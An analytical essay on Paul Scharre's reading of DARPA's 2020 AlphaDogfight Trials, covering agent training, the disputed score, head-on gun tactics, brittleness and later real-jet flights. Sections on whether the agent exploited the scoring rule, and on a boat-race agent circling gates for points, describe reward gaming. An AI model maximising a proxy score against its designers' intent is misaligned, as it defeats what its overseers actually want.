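# Paul Scharre's Reading of the AlphaDogfight Trials in Four Battlegrounds and at CNAS

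## The 2020 simulated dogfight and the book that took it up

The AlphaDogfight Trials were a contest that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran from September 2019 to August 2020. Eight teams built artificial intelligence (AI) agents, programs that choose their own actions, to fly simulated F-16 fighters in close combat. The agents fought opponents supplied by the organisers, and later each other. On 20 August 2020 the winning agent, built by Heron Systems, a Maryland company of about 30 people, beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated engagements. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, has since used the match as evidence that machines can fight in ways people cannot.

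Scharre is a former Army Ranger who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him on its podcast. TIME reports that he led the working group that drafted the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, then left the department in 2013 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank on military affairs. By 2023 he was its vice president and director of studies. His first book, *Army of None* (2018), was about autonomous weapons. His second, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), has a wider subject. On its page for the book, CNAS compares AI to mechanisation and electricity and expects it to upset the balance of power among the United States, China and Europe. The contest depends on data, computing power, talent and institutions, and institutions may matter most.

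Scharre has discussed the match, or the test flights that followed it, in at least five places:

- *Four Battlegrounds* itself, which W. W. Norton published in February 2023;
- Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, an essay that he adapted from the book for the online magazine War on the Rocks;
- an interview about the book, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*;
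- an episode of MIT Technology Review's podcast on AI agents piloting a real jet, which CNAS's *AI Enters the Dogfight* (2023) announces;
- a CBS News segment of May 2023, listed on the think tank's site as CNAS's *Autonomous F-16 fighter jets being tested by the U.S. military* (2023).

All of these are Scharre's own work or appearances, so the reading of the dogfight that might seem to be CNAS's is largely his own.

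### Why DARPA started with a dogfight

A dogfight is close-range combat between fighter aircraft within sight of each other, which the military also calls within-visual-range combat. Each pilot tries to point the aircraft's nose at the opponent while keeping the opponent from doing the same, and the classic way to do both is to get behind. Such fights have become unlikely. Trevithick (2020), in *AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight*, quotes Colonel Dan Javorsek, the Air Force officer who ran the programme for DARPA, who admitted this but called the dogfight "a gateway into these more demanding scenarios", such as attacks on enemy air defences.

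In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) describe the agent that Lockheed Martin entered. They point out that human pilots also have to master the basic manoeuvres of close combat before moving on to escort duty or suppressing air defences. They add that flight-control software in service, such as autopilots and terrain avoidance, still follows fixed rules, and they attribute this to a general lack of trust in AI.

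The trials were mainly meant to build pilots' trust in AI. They prepared for a larger DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution, in which an agent would handle the manoeuvring while the pilot on board supervised several aircraft as a kind of battle manager. Pilots are unlikely to hand over the controls to software they think flies badly. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Javorsek describes the goal as "to earn the respect of a fighter pilot" and, through that pilot, of the wider community.

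This helps explain why the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the simulator and hosted the contest, staged it like a video-game tournament, with a studio, commentators and a public stream. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, the laboratory's own history of the project, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) report more than 440,000 YouTube views of the final event. They also list a second purpose, to draw in companies that did not usually work for the Defense Department. The match against the human pilot was therefore a demonstration for an audience and was not designed to measure precisely how much better the agent was.

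### How the agents learned to fly

Both finalists, Heron and Lockheed Martin, trained their agents by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, including the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft. It chooses an action, here a setting of the throttle and flight controls. The simulator then computes the next state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. Training adjusts the policy over a huge number of repetitions to increase the total reward.

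An agent that only repeats what has worked so far will miss better moves, while one that experiments all the time never profits from what it has learned. Lockheed's algorithm, soft actor-critic, builds this trade-off into its goal. As Pope and colleagues set it out, leaving aside the discounting of later rewards, the algorithm looks for the policy π that maximises the expected sum, over all time steps t, of

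r_t + α · H(π(· | s_t))

Here r_t is the reward at step t, s_t is the state, and H is the entropy of the policy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its choices. α sets how much weight entropy gets relative to reward. The smaller α is, the less the agent explores and the more it settles on actions that have earned high rewards.

Heron began with the same algorithm. Brett Darcey, the company's vice president, told Overt Defense in *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that in about February or March 2020, after performance had stopped improving, the team switched to proximal policy optimization, which keeps each update to the policy small, and more or less restarted the training.

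Dogfighting is also hard to learn because the natural reward is rare. An agent scores only when its aircraft's nose points almost exactly at an opponent within range, and an untrained agent flying at random may never manage that. Developers can add smaller rewards for steps in the right direction, called reward shaping, or start the agent on easier tasks and work up. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping can encourage unintended behaviour and that it narrows what the agent can discover, because the developer has already supplied part of the solution. Heron kept its shaping simple, basing the reward mainly on the angle and distance to the target.

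In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. The laboratory's version, a training system called the Coliseum, keeps a store of past agents. The newest agent plays against them until it wins a set share of its games. The system then freezes a copy, adds it to the store, and continues training against the larger group. It rates all the agents with Elo scores, the method chess federations use to rank players, and picks strong opponents more often than weak ones. Varied opponents matter because an agent trained against only one learns little beyond how that opponent plays.

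Heron used a competitive league of this general kind, which Darcey likened to the one behind AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Darcey said the agent Heron submitted had 31 years of simulated flying experience. That total is uncertain, because the interviewer cited four billion training steps and Darcey thought each lasted a tenth of a second, which would come to less than 13 years. On either figure, the agent had far more practice than any human pilot could get, and it had practiced in this exact simulator.

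### From eight teams to one

DARPA chose Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSys Science, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. Their methods ranged from hand-written rules to pure machine learning. Work started on 30 September 2019, and the first trial followed in November, according to Trevithick and the laboratory's history (DARPA's summary gives October). The second was in January 2020. In both, the teams faced opponents written by APL, the simplest of which, "Zombie", flew straight and level like a cruise missile. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the agents kept flying into the ground early on. By January, the leading agents were flying something like a fighter pilot's basic manoeuvres.

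DARPA had planned a closed final in Las Vegas in April, but because of the pandemic it extended the programme and moved the final online to 18–20 August. It also added an online round in May, in which the agents fought each other for the first time. Darcey said that his team, Heron, had been well ahead in the spring, got stuck while the others caught up, and pulled away again only towards the end. He was not sure that Heron would have won if the final had been held in June or July.

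On the first day of the final, the eight agents flew against opponents provided by APL, and on the second they fought each other. The best four went into a knockout on the third day. Each match had 20 engagements, and neither side started with an advantage. An engagement that lasted 300 simulated seconds counted as a draw, so the kills in a match need not add up to 20.

| Match, 20 August 2020 | Kills |
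|---|---|
| Semi-final: Lockheed Martin v. PhysicsAI | 13–2 |
| Semi-final: Heron Systems v. Aurora Flight Sciences | 17–2 |
| Final: Heron Systems v. Lockheed Martin | 16–4 |

DeMay and colleagues attribute Heron's success to aggressive and very accurate gun attacks from in front of the opponent. The Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills and 16 losses for Heron's agent against other programs.

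### Five engagements with "Banger"

The human opponent was identified only by the call sign "Banger". The pilot flew F-16s for the District of Columbia Air National Guard and had graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, which trains experienced pilots to teach others. Banger sat in a mock cockpit and wore a virtual-reality headset. Its display was meant to match the information available to the agent. It showed range, closing speed and the opponent's relative position, pointed towards the other aircraft when it left the field of view, and flashed red when the pilot was taking damage. The agent worked from exact data on both aircraft.

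The two sides started each of the five engagements on equal terms, at varying altitudes. Most were short, and Heron's agent scored quick kills at the merge, when two fighters flying towards each other pass. Banger had watched the agent's earlier matches and tried to evade its opening attack, with little success. "Standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working," Banger said between rounds (Fortune, 2020). When Banger dodged the oncoming aircraft, the agent could twist round behind more easily than a human pilot would.

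The fifth engagement lasted longer because Banger manoeuvred hard out of plane, climbing or diving away from the plane in which the two aircraft were turning. Banger survived the first few merges this way, but the agent still won.

### Five–nil or fifteen–nil

DARPA reports that the AI won 5–0 in "five straight dogfights". Its fellow organiser, Johns Hopkins APL, gives the same score in its press release and a later history, as do journalists who covered the event. Scharre's essay instead opens with an AI beating the pilot 15–0, and he again says "Fifteen to zero" in the Council on Foreign Relations interview. He names no source for the number in either place. The extract that CNAS reposted from the War on the Rocks essay also gives the score as 15–0.

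The Lockheed paper may explain the figure. Pope and colleagues write that all four teams in the knockout had the chance to fly a best-of-five match against a graduate of the weapons course, and that Lockheed's agent won its match 5–0. If a third team also won 5–0, the agents' combined record would be 15–0. The figure could instead come from three pilots flying five engagements each, since Defense Daily's *Heron Systems Wins Crown in DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* mentions Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps pilots. Both explanations are conjecture that no source confirms, and DeMay and colleagues describe only one match against a human on the final day, Heron's against Banger. If the first explanation is right, Scharre's essay credits Heron's agent with some of its rivals' wins.

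The figure to use for Heron's match is 5–0. The agent won every engagement on either count, so the correction does not affect Scharre's main point, but it reduces the evidence. Fifteen straight wins would suggest that a good pilot had plenty of time to adapt and could not, while five leave open whether he could have adapted with more time, particularly since Banger lasted longest in the last engagement, after changing tactics.

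Scharre made a second slip in the interview and corrected it on the spot. He first said that the human "didn't get a single shot off". When the host, James Lindsay, asked him to repeat that, he changed it to no kills, and then to shooting without hitting anything. Reports from 2020 differ in the same way. The Center for Public Integrity wrote that Banger never fired, while the military news site Sandboxx wrote that the pilot never scored a hit. The distinction means less in the simulator than it would in the air. Pope and colleagues explain that their agent took no actual shots, because the simulator deducted health whenever one aircraft held the other within a narrow cone ahead of its nose. *Highway to the Danger Zone*, a podcast episode from the defence research organisation CNA, perhaps has the most exact wording, that Heron's agent never let the pilot reach a valid targeting solution.

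## Head-on gunshots: Scharre's case that machines fight differently

Scharre cares less about the score than about how the agent won. It relied on head-on gunshots (pilots call them forward-quarter gunshots), which are fired from in front of the opponent as the two aircraft close nose to nose. Scharre's essay says the agent beat an experienced pilot with a shot that pilots are not allowed to attempt in training, because two aircraft racing towards each other can easily collide. It adds that nobody programmed the agent to attack this way. The essay concludes that AI can both fly familiar tactics better and open up ways of fighting that people cannot use.

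Scharre argues that this "inhuman advantage" helps only armed forces that understand where AI is strong and where it is weak, and he thinks describing AI as a teammate or copilot makes this harder to understand. He recommends spending more on prototypes, experiments and war games.

### Better aim and new tactics

Scharre claims both that AI agents have superhuman speed and precision and that they find tactics people would not. These claims need different evidence. Scharre links them by writing that precision "opens up novel strategies unavailable to humans", with the head-on gunshot as an example. On this account, the tactic is new because AI agents can aim precisely enough to rely on it. A human pilot may know the shot but be unable to rely on it.

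Pilots already knew about the head-on gunshot, as the ban on it shows. The agent's contribution was to build its whole plan around a shot that pilots had rejected as too dangerous and too unlikely to hit. This is good evidence of the agent's precision, but much weaker evidence that AI invents tactics.

Scharre expects militaries to trust an agent's precision sooner than its strange plans. He notes that people often regard superhuman speed in computer games as cheating, and that programmers slow their agents down to human reaction times. He accepts that the dogfighting agent's use of a forbidden shot could also look unfair. But "War isn't fair", he writes, and armed forces will probably welcome anything that shoots faster and straighter. An agent with opaque reasoning and an unknown long-term plan is a "harder sell" than one with quick reflexes, whose value a commander can see. The dogfight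 therefore best supports the part of his case that militaries would most easily accept.

### What counted as a gunshot

An aircraft lost health whenever it was inside its opponent's weapons engagement zone, the narrow cone ahead of the opponent's nose. Pope and colleagues give the dimensions. The cone was 2 degrees across, so the attacker's nose could be at most one degree off target, and it ran from 500 to 3,000 feet ahead of the aircraft. Inside it, the damage per second was

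D = (3000 − d) / 2500

where d is the distance between the aircraft in feet. The rate rises from zero at the far end of the zone to 1 at the near end. It does not depend on which way the target is facing, so a hit from the front costs as much health as a hit from behind. The agents could adjust their controls 50 times per simulated second.

Two aircraft closing head-on at 1,400 feet per second would cross the 2,500-foot zone in about 1.8 seconds, giving an agent about 90 control steps. The damage rate climbs evenly from 0 to 1 as they close, so it averages one half, and an agent with perfect aim throughout would deal about 0.89 units of damage.

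Three quarters of that damage comes in the nearer half of the zone. An agent that breaks off at 800 feet instead of 500 does about 23 per cent less damage, though its attack is only a fifth of a second shorter. The formula thus rewards the agent that keeps pointing at its opponent longest. The damage stops at 500 feet, when the aircraft are little more than a third of a second from meeting.

Pope and colleagues do not say how much health each aircraft started with, so 0.89 units is not necessarily 89 per cent of a kill. Judging roughly from the fights, a good pass probably did heavy damage without always being fatal. Lockheed's agent usually did not survive its first head-on exchange with Heron's, and Banger lasted a little longer. Colin Price, who commanded a Navy F/A-18 squadron, reviewed Banger's match in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real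 Pilot* and counted 15 valid uses of the gun by Heron's agent over the five engagements, or three for each kill.

Scharre's score of 15–0 may have a simpler origin than a total across several teams or pilots. Price counted no valid shots by the human. If Scharre or his source mistook the tally of gunshots from that one match for a tally of wins, the result would be exactly 15–0. This too is conjecture.

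### Where the tactic came from

Scharre writes that the agent "learned this tactic all on its own." Heron's account supports this narrow point. Darcey told Overt Defense that the team never instructed the agent to shoot at the merge and did not expect it to.

His explanation, which he offered as the team's best guess, was that as the agents in Heron's training league mastered conventional manoeuvring, they became so hard to get behind that many of their fights ended in draws. Some agents then started winning by opening with a head-on shot and, if the opponent avoided it, manoeuvring to create another. These agents rose to the top of the league, and Heron picked its entry from among the winners. The team had also taught its agents expert handling of the aircraft, which a one-degree cone demands, before teaching them to recognise opportunities. Darcey compared this to basketball, where a plan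 to drive to the basket is useless to a player without the body control to get there.

People still chose what the agents would learn from, and nothing in Darcey's description of Heron's simple reward favours attacking from behind.

Lockheed's agent shows how much such a choice can matter. It consisted of three separately trained policies and a selector that chose among them ten times a second. One of them, the "control zone" policy, earned reward for pointing at the opponent from directly behind, and lost reward when the opponent did the same to it. It learned to get on the opponent's tail and stay there. For the other two, the "shooter" policies, the team replaced that part of the reward with a penalty that depends only on the track angle θ, the angle in degrees between the agent's nose and the opponent:

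r = −(θ / 180)^(4/9)

The exponent makes the last few degrees count heavily. An agent 18 degrees off target pays a penalty of about 0.36, and one that is 1 degree off still incurs about 0.10. The penalty does not depend on which way the opponent is facing, and Pope and colleagues explain that the shooter policies therefore learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. The reward was not the only difference, because the shooters also started most of their practice fights with one aircraft already in the other's sights. Even so, the same team, using the same algorithm and simulator, trained an agent that chased its opponent's tail with one reward and agents that attacked head-on with another.

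The rules on collisions also encouraged head-on attacks. Pope and colleagues write that an engagement ended when time ran out or when one aircraft's health reached zero, either from damage or from dropping below 1,000 feet. They mention no penalty for a collision, and without one, agents would not have learned in training to keep their distance. Lockheed did add its own penalty for flying too close, but only to the control zone policy, and only to stop it overshooting an opponent it was chasing. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Heron's agent sometimes veered away within 100 feet of a crash.

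The agent discovered the manoeuvre without instruction, as Scharre says, but "all on its own" leaves out how strongly the simulator and the reward favoured that discovery. Two companies with different designs both ended up with agents that attacked head-on, as one would expect if the rules made such attacks advantageous.

### Did the agent exploit the scoring rule?

A sceptic can go further and say that the agent won a game whose rules left out everything that makes the head-on gunshot a bad idea. The dangers include collision and debris, and debris would still be a danger in wartime. Pilots in training normally stay at least 500 feet apart, partly because, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage and ruin an engine. In the simulator, the agent scored damage fastest just as it reached 500 feet.

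The final against Lockheed gives this objection some support. Lockheed's agent scored 7 per cent more shots than Heron's but did less damage with each, because it fired from farther away. Inside 800 feet it tended to stop attacking and position itself for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking. Pope and colleagues suspect this was because they had given the aircraft ten times the normal health in training, so that fights would last longer and the agents would see more gunfire. Their agent seems to have learned to save itself for later passes, but in the contest it rarely survived to fly them. They add that it could not see its opponent's health and sometimes let a nearly beaten opponent go. Heron's agent often finished these fights with little health left. A detail of how one team prepared for the scoring rule, with no counterpart in real air combat, may have had a large effect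 on the result.

The reply is that Banger flew under the same rule. He also faced no real danger of collision, had seen the agent's attack in earlier matches, and could have done damage by pointing his nose at the oncoming aircraft. By Price's count, he never did. Both sides could benefit from head-on attacks under the rule, but only the agent aimed well enough to do so. Ben Bell, Heron's senior machine learning engineer, gave Sandboxx a similar account of the fights with Lockheed. He said both aircraft were pointing at each other and doing damage, and Heron won when the opponent's nose slipped off target by a degree.

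Darcey said that when Lockheed's agent or Banger refused the head-on pass, Heron's agent could still get behind them by conventional manoeuvring. Lockheed's team disagrees, and remembers its own agent usually gaining the advantage if it survived the first exchange. But neither account implies that Heron's agent was helpless against a human without the head-on shot.

The reply is right about precision, but it does not show that people cannot make the shot. Scharre made that stronger claim when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that the shot was "basically impossible for humans". Banger had learned to fight under rules that forbid head-on gunshots and, according to DeMay and colleagues, flew much as F-16 pilots are taught to. The agent had spent the equivalent of years practising in this simulator. Giving a pilot a few weeks to practise the shot there would have been a better test of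 human limits. Darcey readily agreed that the agent had a great advantage and that people had oversold the result. He said the aim was to show that the technology deserved to be taken seriously.

### What fighter pilots made of it

Scharre's essay quotes an unnamed fighter pilot who called the agent's shooting a "superhuman capability" and its split-second shots "almost impossible" for people. The closest match on record comes from Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated on the final for DARPA. According to the magazine Coffee or Die, Mock credited the agent with a "superhuman aiming ability". The wording is different, so Mock may not be the pilot Scharre quoted. Mock also said the trial was "a far cry" from going out and flying an F-16.

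Price's assessment in The War Zone is more detailed and a little more cautious than Scharre's. To hit a target with the gun, a pilot has to continuously judge its plane of motion, its range and how far ahead of it to aim, all at the same time. This is hard even from behind, when the two aircraft are closing slowly. In a head-on merge, the pilot has about three seconds to do it while also avoiding a crash. Price calls this a "low probability shot" and adds that pilots don't usually try it because they cannot train for it. If Price is right, Scharre's "split second" and "basically impossible" overstate the difficulty, and part of that difficulty comes from the training ban.

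Price was most impressed by how quickly the agent could refine its aim without attending to self-preservation. He thinks this would carry over to missiles, since tracking a target, assessing the shot and firing is much the same process as with a gun. He expects that an AI given the data he has in his cockpit could take a valid missile shot faster than he could. That would matter more than the head-on gunshots, because it does not depend on flying straight at the enemy.

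He also credited the agent with managing its speed and altitude efficiently, which requires some concentration even from a skilled pilot, and with tolerating hard turns. In the last engagement both aircraft circled at 9 g, nine times the force of gravity. Price once sustained this for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge, then went home and took a nap. Banger felt none of it in his mock cockpit, so the simulated fight was physically easier for him than a real one would have been.

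Sandboxx also remarked on the agent's boldness, likening its head-on passes to playing chicken, and reported that pilots pointed out that such flying would break the rules in training. Bell said the agent gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and limiting its own risk, and would take a head-on pass if it estimated a 51 per cent chance of a kill. He added that Heron could make the agent more careful by giving its own safety more weight.

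Few pilots would accept nearly even odds, but a commander might if the aircraft had nobody on board. Peter Singer, a fellow at the think tank New America, told the Center for Public Integrity that AI-flown aircraft could be particularly useful as sacrifices, drawing enemy fire away from human pilots. This expendability supports Scharre's conclusion better than the idea of an alien intelligence does. Machines may fight differently partly because their owners are more willing to lose them, and because developers can set how much risk they take.

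The same boldness would be a problem in a formation. Darcey pointed out that no human wingman will fly those head-on passes, and that in a two-against-two fight, an agent would perform badly if its tactics assumed that its partner would. Heron's agent could not take any input from a person. Scharre allows in his essay that alien ways of thinking may be a handicap when AI has to cooperate with people, and that developers may need to train such systems specifically to act like humans.

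Price was ready to have AI help him aim and fire. The computer in his F/A-18 already overrules control inputs that would make the aircraft depart from controlled flight, and he described himself as only "a voting member" on the flight controls. His preference fits Scharre's prediction about trust, since he wanted the machine's help with aiming but was content to let the debate over rules of engagement take longer.

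## Game agents, hidden Marines and real F-16 flights: how far the result carries over

In the War on the Rocks essay, Scharre bases his case on five game-playing programs as well as the dogfight: AlphaGo (the board game go), AlphaZero (chess), Libratus (poker), AlphaStar (StarCraft II) and OpenAI Five (Dota 2, a computer game in which two teams of five fight over a map). He argues that the strengths these programs share would be valuable in war.

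### What Scharre takes from the games

Speed is the most obvious advantage of AI agents. Scharre points out that they keep some of this advantage even when developers slow them down. OpenAI Five played with a 200-millisecond delay, meant to match human reactions, and still countered attacks faster than people could respond.

Agents can also attend to more at once. In StarCraft II, an agent can take in the whole map, while a person watches one part at a time. Agents also make fewer careless mistakes. After playing AlphaStar, the professional player Grzegorz Komincz said he had realised how much his own game relied on forcing opponents into errors.

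Scharre's main example of coordination is again OpenAI Five, whose five agents timed joint attacks to do exactly the damage they needed. They also moved around the map more flexibly than human teams, whose members tend to keep to their own areas.

Scharre's evidence on risk-taking is more mixed. Libratus sometimes bet twenty times the pot. AlphaZero gives up pieces early for a long-term advantage, but AlphaGo plays safe once it is ahead, because its designers built it to maximise its chance of winning, not its margin of victory. Scharre first lists aggressiveness among the agents' advantages, then writes that they are not generally more aggressive or more cautious than people, only better at adjusting to the situation. The second claim fits his examples better but fits the dogfight rather badly. Heron's agent won mostly by repeating one aggressive opening, and in the final it beat Lockheed's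 agent, which switched between bolder and more careful policies.

Scharre makes his largest claim about command and control, the processes by which a military gathers information, decides and coordinates its forces. Since both sides in these computer games have the same units, he attributes the agents' victories to better decisions. He suggests a military that trained algorithms for command and control could leave its competitors "demoralized and helpless". He repeated the argument to the forecasters Rai Sur, Nuño Sempere and colleagues in *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*. Looking 15 to 30 years ahead, he expected commanders to start by reviewing plans drawn up by AI, and to trust the plans more if they proved better than their own.

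The dogfight is evidence of speed and precision, but it adds little to this part of the argument. Heron's agent flew one aircraft against one opponent for a few minutes at most, so it had no forces to coordinate and little to plan.

Scharre does not discuss another difference between the dogfight and the games. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at go, the same game it had practised, whereas a simulated dogfight stands in for one between real aircraft. The game results show that a trained agent can outplay experts in the environment where it trained, as Heron's agent did, but they cannot show how much of its skill would carry over to a real aircraft.

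### Brittle agents

Scharre writes that the algorithms and tactics that won at chess, go, poker, StarCraft II and Dota 2 would not carry over to real combat, although the agents' general strengths could be extremely valuable there. He also warns that game-playing agents are often brittle, meaning their performance drops sharply when conditions differ from those they trained on.

OpenAI Five is his most detailed example. Its final version played more than 7,000 games online against about 15,000 people and won 99.4 per cent of them. But it played a restricted form of Dota 2, without certain characters and actions. In one match OpenAI let the audience choose the agents' characters, and they chose a bad team. The agents stuck to their familiar tactics, which did not suit those characters, and played poorly. Whenever the game's developer added characters, items or maps, OpenAI's researchers had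 to adapt the model through what they called "surgery", because retraining from scratch would have taken too long and cost too much.

The 99.4 per cent measures how well the agents played under conditions they had practised. In a war, the enemy chooses the conditions and can change them without notice. How much this matters depends partly on how fast people can repair the agent. The poker professionals sometimes found situations that Libratus handled badly, but its researchers ran extra calculations on those situations overnight, and it quickly improved.

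In Scharre's other main example, the opponents were trying to break the system. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that a DARPA programme had trained an AI system to detect people by recording Marines walking around for a week. The team then parked a robot carrying the system at an intersection and challenged the Marines to approach from 300 metres away and touch it undetected. All of them succeeded. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* reproduces the passage from *Four Battlegrounds*, which puts the number of Marines at eight. Two somersaulted the whole way, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and another dressed up as a fir tree. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* identifies the programme as Squad X, which DARPA meant to make infantry squads more aware of their surroundings.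 The story is one programme manager's recollection and gives no measure of how well the detector worked otherwise, but it shows how a system trained on walking people can miss people who move differently or disguise themselves.

A third example, a simulated boat race, shows a different fault. WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) describes an agent that built up an unbeatable score by circling through the same gate again and again, and never finished the race. Its environment had not changed, but the score people had given it to maximise did not match what they wanted. The head-on attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials, which the scoring rule encouraged, resemble this more than the Marines' tricks.

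### Does the warning cover the dogfight?

Scharre applies the warning to AI systems in general rather than to Heron's agent specifically. The essay's list of games whose algorithms would not carry over omits the dogfight, but the list appears in a passage on strategy games, so the omission does not imply that he thought the agent was ready for real combat. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, he discussed brittleness soon after describing the dogfight because the host had asked about the pitfalls of relying on AI. His examples were the Marines and an early version of AlphaGo, which reportedly played much worse when the board size changed slightly.

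The book's story about the Marines is also about a detector, not a pilot. In a passage from the book republished as *Hyperwar*, Scharre urges humility about predicting how AI will change war because the deep learning revolution was only a decade old, but this caution is also general. CNAS does not mention brittleness in its summaries of his MIT Technology Review and CBS News appearances. In the CBS summary, it writes that in simulations "the AI already outflies trained human pilots".

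Scharre uses the dogfight to show what AI can do and takes his examples of weakness from elsewhere, which leaves a gap in the argument because weaknesses also appeared in the trials. Pope and colleagues found that Lockheed's agent could get different results from identical fights when they ran it on a different type of graphics processor. Given the same inputs, the same network produced outputs that differed by about a millionth. At 50 control steps per simulated second, these differences added up until some wins became losses and vice versa. The team dealt with this by training the agent on state values cut to six decimal places and control settings cut to two.

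This is not quite brittleness in Scharre's sense, since some results improved and others worsened, and Pope and colleagues do not report that the agent won less often overall. But a real aircraft would introduce much larger differences than a new processor. The team also randomly varied some of the starting positions in training to keep the agent from fitting too closely to the ones used in the contest.

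### What the simulator left out

Pope and colleagues describe the simulator's model of the F-16's flight as high-fidelity. The agents had to fly with the same main controls as a pilot and could not select ready-made manoeuvres. The larger simplifications were in what the agents knew, what weapons they had and whom they fought.

The agents had perfect state information, meaning they knew the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that this was unrealistic. In real flight, a pilot or an agent has to locate the opponent using eyesight, radar and other sensors, which may be late, wrong or jammed.

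The Decoder, an AI news site, argued that Banger was at a clear disadvantage because he had to rely on his eyes in a low-resolution headset while the agent received the opponent's coordinates directly. That leaves out the headset's extra displays, which APL refined with current and former pilots to match the agent's information. The agent probably still had an advantage, though a smaller one than The Decoder suggests, because a person glancing at gauges in a hard turn will absorb less than a program that receives every value directly.

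The match's realism matters more here than its fairness. Even if the headset had made the two sides equal, both would have known more than they could in a real fight. The Marines beat the detector because it had to recognise them, but Heron's agent did not have to recognise anything. Banger had no equivalent of the Marines' cardboard box. He could not hide in cloud, approach out of the sun, jam a radar or release decoys, so the match could not show whether the agent had a similar weakness.

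The weapons were simplified too. Pressman (2020), in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*, compares the simulated gun to a laser beam. Real bullets take time to arrive, so a pilot has to aim ahead of a moving target, but neither side had to do that here. There were no missiles, although fighters carry them for close combat as well as long range. Each side flew without wingmen against a single opponent, entirely within visual range and with no risk of injury.

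DARPA acknowledged these limits. Colonel Javorsek told Pressman that the results came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers", and added, "We pilots never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone." According to The Decoder, Heron's developers said it remained to be seen whether an AI pilot could beat a human in real conditions. Lockheed's team planned to retrain its agents with incomplete and estimated information and with models of other aircraft, then test them on small drones before moving to full-sized jets.

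### AI agents in a real F-16

DARPA's larger programme, Air Combat Evolution, also moved from simulation to real aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that in early December 2022 developers loaded their agents into the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, and flew it over several days. CNAS says there were a dozen test flights. The defence company Shield AI had bought Heron Systems in 2021, according to The Aviationist's *Artificial Intelligence Successfully Piloted The X-62 VISTA* (2023). The flights therefore tested the general approach and were not a rematch for the agent that had beaten Banger.

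A safety pilot was on board, and the opponents and weapons were simulated. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who was running the programme by then, said the team met no major problems but saw "some differences" from the simulations, as it had expected. He did not say how large they were. In Popular Science's *Why DARPA put AI at the controls of a fighter jet*, Hefron calls this the first time AI had controlled a fighter jet in within-visual-range manoeuvring. The flights are good evidence that such agents can fly a real fighter, but because the opponents were simulated, they provide little evidence about whether the agents can beat a person.

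An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the aircraft's safety system let the team fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours. Such quick updates are a practical answer to brittleness, much like the overnight repairs to Libratus, but they depend on engineers finding the weakness before an enemy does.

The first real dogfight against a crewed F-16 took place in September 2023, and the Air Force announced it the following April. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to passes at 1,200 miles per hour. People aboard the X-62A could take control at any time, but over 21 test flights they never had to. The Air Force would not say who won, but GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone* reports that the military called the test a success, which makes sense if the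 aim was to show that an agent could fly safely close to another aircraft.

### "Roughly an even fight"

The closest thing to a published result came from Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, who flew in the front seat of the X-62A on 2 May 2024 with a safety pilot behind him. According to the Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, neither of them touched the controls. The aircraft flew a series of planned test points, each covering part of a dogfight. Task & Purpose reported that the opponent was a human-piloted jet and that the manoeuvres reached 5 g, well below the 9 g in Banger's last simulated engagement.

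Kendall described the contest afterwards at an AI conference in Washington. As quoted in Sandboxx's *The Air Force’s dogfighting AI is already roughly equal in skill*, he said the human pilot was very good, with two or three thousand hours of experience, and called it "roughly an even fight." He thought the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot. An Associated Press report carried in PBS News' *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader* went further, stating that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots in the air, but that there had been only about two dozen such flights since September 2023.

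The move to real flight may well explain some of the apparent large drop from 5–0 in the simulator to roughly even in the air, but too much else changed to measure its effect. The agents and the human pilot were different. With people in both aircraft, the agent was presumably not free to press head-on attacks to within a few hundred feet, so the safety rules probably removed the tactic that had beaten Banger. It is also unclear what Kendall was counting, since the Air Force published no scores and his own flight consisted of parts of a dogfight. Because he was also an enthusiastic supporter of the technology, his verdict is better treated as an informed impression than as a test result.

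Even so, matching a pilot with thousands of hours of experience in a real jet less than four years after the trials is impressive, and it is evidence that the 2020 result was not just a product of the simulator. But an even fight does not show an "inhuman advantage", so it supports a more modest claim than Scharre's. If the AP report is right, some agents had already beaten human pilots, but without knowing how they won, it is hard to tell whether they fought differently from people or simply flew better.

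### Longer ranges and combat drones

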